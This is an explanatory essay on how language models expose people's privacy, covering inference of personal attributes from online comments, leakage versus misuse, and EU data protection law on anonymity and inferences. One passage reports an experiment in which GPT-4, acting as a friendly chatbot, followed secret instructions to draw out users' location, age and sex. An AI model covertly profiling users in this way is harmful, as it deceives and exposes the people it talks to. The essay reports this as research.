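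Human readers could have made most of these inferences too, but the model made them at about a hundredth of the cost and in less than a hundredth of the time. Someone who would never pay an investigator to read a stranger's comments could therefore use a model to profile thousands of people.

Removing obvious details gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool deleted names, places, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right, using clues such as local slang. In another experiment, GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. It guessed correctly 59% of the time, but GPT-4 also simulated the users, so real people might reveal more or less.

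Later researchers have needed substitutes for real profiles like these, which nobody can safely publish. According to *SPARC* (2026), one team released over 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people, and checked that the conclusions matched those from real data. More recent models still make such inferences, though better for some attributes than for others. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking received high scores for about two-thirds of its inferences about where users lived, but for 45% of those about their families. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's accuracy on Reddit.

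A model can also guess from stereotypes, for example by assuming that anyone who writes about engines is a man. That is ordinary imputation, whereas the hook turn is evidence about this particular writer. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tried to exclude stereotypes by telling the model to use only concrete clues about the user and to answer "Unknown" if there were none. An instruction can't guarantee that a model will avoid stereotypes, but comparing its answers with and without the instruction would show roughly how much it relies on them.

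### Leakage or misuse?

In 2022, Hannah Brown and colleagues argued in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that the field has concentrated on the wrong problem, because privacy in language depends on context. Ana might tell a friend about her illness but not want her employer to know, and the friend might mention it to others in different words. Techniques that protect one record or delete one kind of detail can't protect the secret in all these conversations. Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for the public.

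*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists five ways in which language models can expose people, and only one of them is repeating training data. The others are leaks of users' chats by the provider, leaks by AI agents that have access to private documents, inference of hidden attributes, and searches that gather scattered facts about someone. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a hidden part of a web page. Websites often ask for a pet's name when someone has forgotten a password, so a thief could use the name to take over an account.

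They also classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade. About 92% dealt with memorization of training data or with protecting chats from direct exposure. Agents, inference and searches together accounted for less than 8%. Researchers have therefore neglected these problems, but showing that the problems do more harm than memorization would require counting victims instead of papers.

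Someone with the narrow view of leakage can accept all these dangers and still argue that inferring a stranger's location is misuse of a general ability rather than leakage of training data. If OpenAI retrained GPT-4 without anything the Melbourne driver had written, the new model would almost certainly give the same answer, because many other people have written about hook turns. The driver published the clue, and the attacker copied it into the prompt. On this view, the model added only general knowledge about Melbourne and so leaked nothing about the driver from its training data.

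As with Ben, removing duplicates, deleting someone's posts from the training data or training with differential privacy would not have protected the driver. Neither would Brown's proposal to train only on public writing, since the model needed only public facts about Melbourne.

A company that runs a language model can still refuse requests to profile strangers, though few did in 2023. Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, and Staab and colleagues suspect that many of those refusals were reactions to sensitive subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence.

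An inference can also depend on both sources. If a model had memorized the driver's online biography, it might recognize the writing style and recall the city from the biography. Retraining it without the biography would then change the answer, which would count as a leak even under the narrow view. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the Reddit comments and found only a few common links and quotations. General inference is therefore the more likely explanation for most of their results, although they did not check for memorization of other pages about the same people.

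## What does European data protection law count?

Anyone who trains a model on Europeans' records has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", but not anonymous information. It doesn't define leakage. The hospital's model might itself still contain personal data about patients like Ana. If an insurer runs the model on Ben's symptoms and writes "70% chance of tuberculosis" next to his name, that note may also be personal data about Ben, even though his record was never in the training set.

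### Three tests from 2014

For more than a decade, regulators have judged anonymity by the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. It named three risks:

- Singling out: someone can isolate the records that identify one person.
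- Linkability: someone can tell that two records belong to the same person or group.
- Inference: someone can deduce one attribute from others "with significant probability".

One of its examples of inference is a table of patients that gives only birth year, sex, the start of the postcode and diagnosis. Ten of the 11 men born in 1964 had a heart attack, so anyone who knows that a particular man born that year is in the table can infer with 91% probability that he had one. If he did, the table without his row would still show nine cases among ten men, so the guess hardly depends on his own record. The Working Party counts the table as a failure, although defenders of the narrow view would find little leakage in it.

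Every useful statistic would fail the inference test if the test were read broadly. A study that links smoking to cancer lets readers deduce one attribute from another, and so does any model that predicts a diagnosis from symptoms. The Working Party can't have intended this reading, because it accepts that a statistic such as "this route has 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays" is anonymous. If we know that somebody took the route once on one of those days, we can use that statistic to guess Monday and be right about 72% of the time.

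Data that fails a test isn't automatically personal, but the publisher must thoroughly evaluate the risk of identification. The Working Party gave no rule for telling acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones.

### Singling out by chance

Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim defined the first test mathematically in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020). In their definition, an attacker sees a release and writes down a condition, such as "a woman born on 3 May 1988 who lives in the northern district". The attacker isolates someone if exactly one record in the dataset meets the condition.

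This often happens by chance. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and the attacker, without seeing anything, picks a condition that one person in 1,000 meets. The probability that exactly one patient meets it is

1,000 × (1/1,000) × (999/1,000)^999 ≈ 37%

Cohen and Nissim therefore count only conditions that a random person from the data distribution would almost never meet. If one person in a billion meets the condition, a blind guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of isolating one of the 1,000 patients. An attacker who succeeds regularly must have learned something from the release. Like Narcissus resiliency, the definition discounts what an attacker could have achieved without the real data.

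Differential privacy prevents this kind of singling out. If the hospital had left Ana out of its data, the attacker's condition would fit her with a probability of at most one in a billion. Including her multiplies that probability by at most e^ε. Summed over 1,000 patients with ε = 1, the attacker's chance of success is at most about 3 in a million.

k-anonymity, an older method, doesn't prevent singling out. The publisher makes details less precise until at least k people share each combination. Suppose five patients share a combination so detailed that almost nobody else in the population fits it. The attacker adds an unrelated condition that one person in five meets, such as a birthday in the first six days of the month. The chance that exactly one of the five patients meets it, and is therefore singled out, is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%.

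The Working Party had concluded nearly the opposite. In its summary table, k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, while differential privacy only "may" do so. However, the attacker in this example still doesn't know the isolated patient's name. Cohen and Nissim present their definition as a minimum requirement, so a release that meets it could still break the law.

### When is a model anonymous?

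In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it is not, and that authorities must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person in its training data:

- The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
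- The likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model open to the public may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use.

The EDPB lists membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data among the attacks that developers could test their models against. A model that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to others. The EDPB also suggests that authorities check whether the developer used differential privacy and compare the amount of training data with the number of parameters. Some models can't be anonymous because of their purpose, such as a model trained to imitate a particular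 person's voice.

The test concerns only people in the training data. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to make inferences about other people, but it does not count those inferences against a model's anonymity. The hospital's model could fail the test because of what it reveals about Ana, but not because of what it reveals about Ben.

The EDPB departs from the narrow view because it does not ask whether the model would have given the same answer without Ana's record. It wants evidence that no output relates to anyone in the training data, and it accepts that personal data can be inaccurate because a model has inferred them statistically. When the model predicts tuberculosis from Ana's cough and weight loss, the output arguably relates to her, even though her record hardly affects it.

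An authority that tested attribute inference only on the hospital's own patients could therefore mistake a population pattern for a leak. It would also need results for people like Ben and a baseline without the model.

### Hamburg's view of language models

Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, had argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, so merely storing one does not fall under the GDPR. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relationships between them, and that a token, unlike a customer number, does not refer to a particular person. It added that a model may produce a sentence from its training data by coincidence, and that extracting personal data could take disproportionate effort.

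On this view, Ana can't demand that a developer delete her data from the model, because the model contains none. She can still make demands about what a chatbot built on the model writes about her. The GDPR still covers the training, but if a developer breaks the law during training, that does not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

The argument about coincidence has some support, since Liu and colleagues found that models could complete passages deleted from their training data, though often because near-copies remained. The argument about tokens is weaker, because a compressed file also contains no readable names, yet a program can restore them. The EDPB similarly says that encoded information can still relate to a person. Since researchers have extracted names and phone numbers verbatim from some language models, we can't settle the matter for all of them by describing how they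 store text. The effort needed to extract text also varies greatly between models and texts.

### A narrower inference test

In July 2026 the EDPB published *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft intended to replace the 2014 opinion. The draft keeps the three tests under new names but narrows the inference test to inferences that are "specific and meaningful". PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) explains that such an inference concerns one identified person and relies on the dataset, so nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge of the population.

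In the draft's example, a reader uses patterns in a set of anonymised bank loans to estimate whether a new applicant will default. This inference passes the test if the patterns would apply to the applicant whether or not the applicant's own data were in the file. But membership inference can be enough for a dataset to fail, even if the attacker learns nothing else about the person.

The EDPB has thus moved close to distinguishing record-specific from population-level information. But PPC Land also reads the draft as covering some inferences about people who were never in the data, if these rely on patterns unique to it. Suppose a clinic holds the only large collection of records on a rare disease and finds a new early symptom. An outsider could not have known the pattern without the clinic's data, but the pattern doesn't depend on any one patient. Using it to make a guess about Ben would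 be acceptable under the loan example, but might not be on PPC Land's reading.

The two sides in the census dispute disagreed about the same thing. The EDPB could still clarify the point, since the guidelines were a draft when the public consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

### Personal data for whom?

The Working Party had wanted anonymous data to be anonymous for everybody. Under the new draft, whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The draft follows the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks.

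After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from its former shareholders and creditors. The SRB sent some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key that linked the codes to people. The EU's Court of Justice held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed the authors' opinions. It also held that coded data are personal for a recipient only if the recipient has means of identifying the authors that it is reasonably likely to use. The SRB could identify them, so it still had to tell them that Deloitte might receive their data.

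The attacker's side information therefore matters in law as well as in the mathematics. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymity is not an intrinsic property of the data. Patient records without names might be anonymous for a stranger but personal data for an insurer that can match them to its own files.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding its own version of this rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that the proposal went further than the court had. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October the Council of the EU, which represents the member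 states, decided to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position, so the final negotiations could not begin. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as plans on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

The old definition therefore still applied in late 2026. The Commission's version would make little difference to the insurer's note about Ben, because the insurer knows who he is.

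### When the inference itself is personal data

In its 2017 *Nowak* ruling, the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The court decided that an examiner's comments on an accountancy exam were the candidate's personal data. By the same test, if an insurer uses an estimate of Ben's risk to set his premium, that estimate is very likely to be his personal data.

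The GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveal sensitive facts, such as a person's health or sexual orientation. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can often infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court ruled that the stricter rules apply to data that reveal a sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

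The deduction doesn't have to be certain. In 2024 the court treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although some customers might have been buying medicine for someone else. The court set no minimum probability, so its ruling has the same problem as the 2014 inference test. Kenny and colleagues could predict the race of most North Carolina voters from their names and census blocks. If every such prediction counted, almost any list of names and addresses would be sensitive.

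In both cases, the deduction started from data about the person concerned. The court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, is closer to Ben's situation. SCHUFA scores how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing them with people with similar characteristics. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The GDPR allows these decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The ruling did not depend on whether SCHUFA had revealed anything about the people whose data it used to produce its statistics.

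These rulings suggest that EU law can regulate an inference about a person even when no training record has leaked, though none of them concerned a model trained on other people's medical records. Similarly, the EDPB says that the GDPR applies when someone uses an anonymous model to process personal data, but not when operating the model involves no personal data. So even if the hospital protected Ana well enough for its model to count as anonymous, the insurer would still need a lawful reason to run that model on Ben's symptoms.

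### A right to reasonable inferences

An inference made for a lawful reason can still be unsound. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law protects people much better against misuse of the data they provide than against what companies infer from it. In 2014 the Court of Justice had ruled that an immigration authority's legal analysis of an applicant's case was not the applicant's personal data. In *Nowak* the court interpreted personal data more broadly, but added that candidates can't use their right to correct it to change wrong exam answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that the court mostly leaves it to other areas of law to decide whether an assessment of someone is sound.

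They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning ones that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain

- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from these data,
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this decision,
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

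People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. Ben could use this right whether or not his record was in the training set, and even if the insurer's guess about him was wrong.

The third requirement is the easiest to check, because an auditor can test how often the model is right about new patients, while the first two require moral judgments. An insurer could prove its estimates are accurate and still have no acceptable reason to charge Ben more because he coughs. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a change in the law, and the GDPR still contains no such general right.
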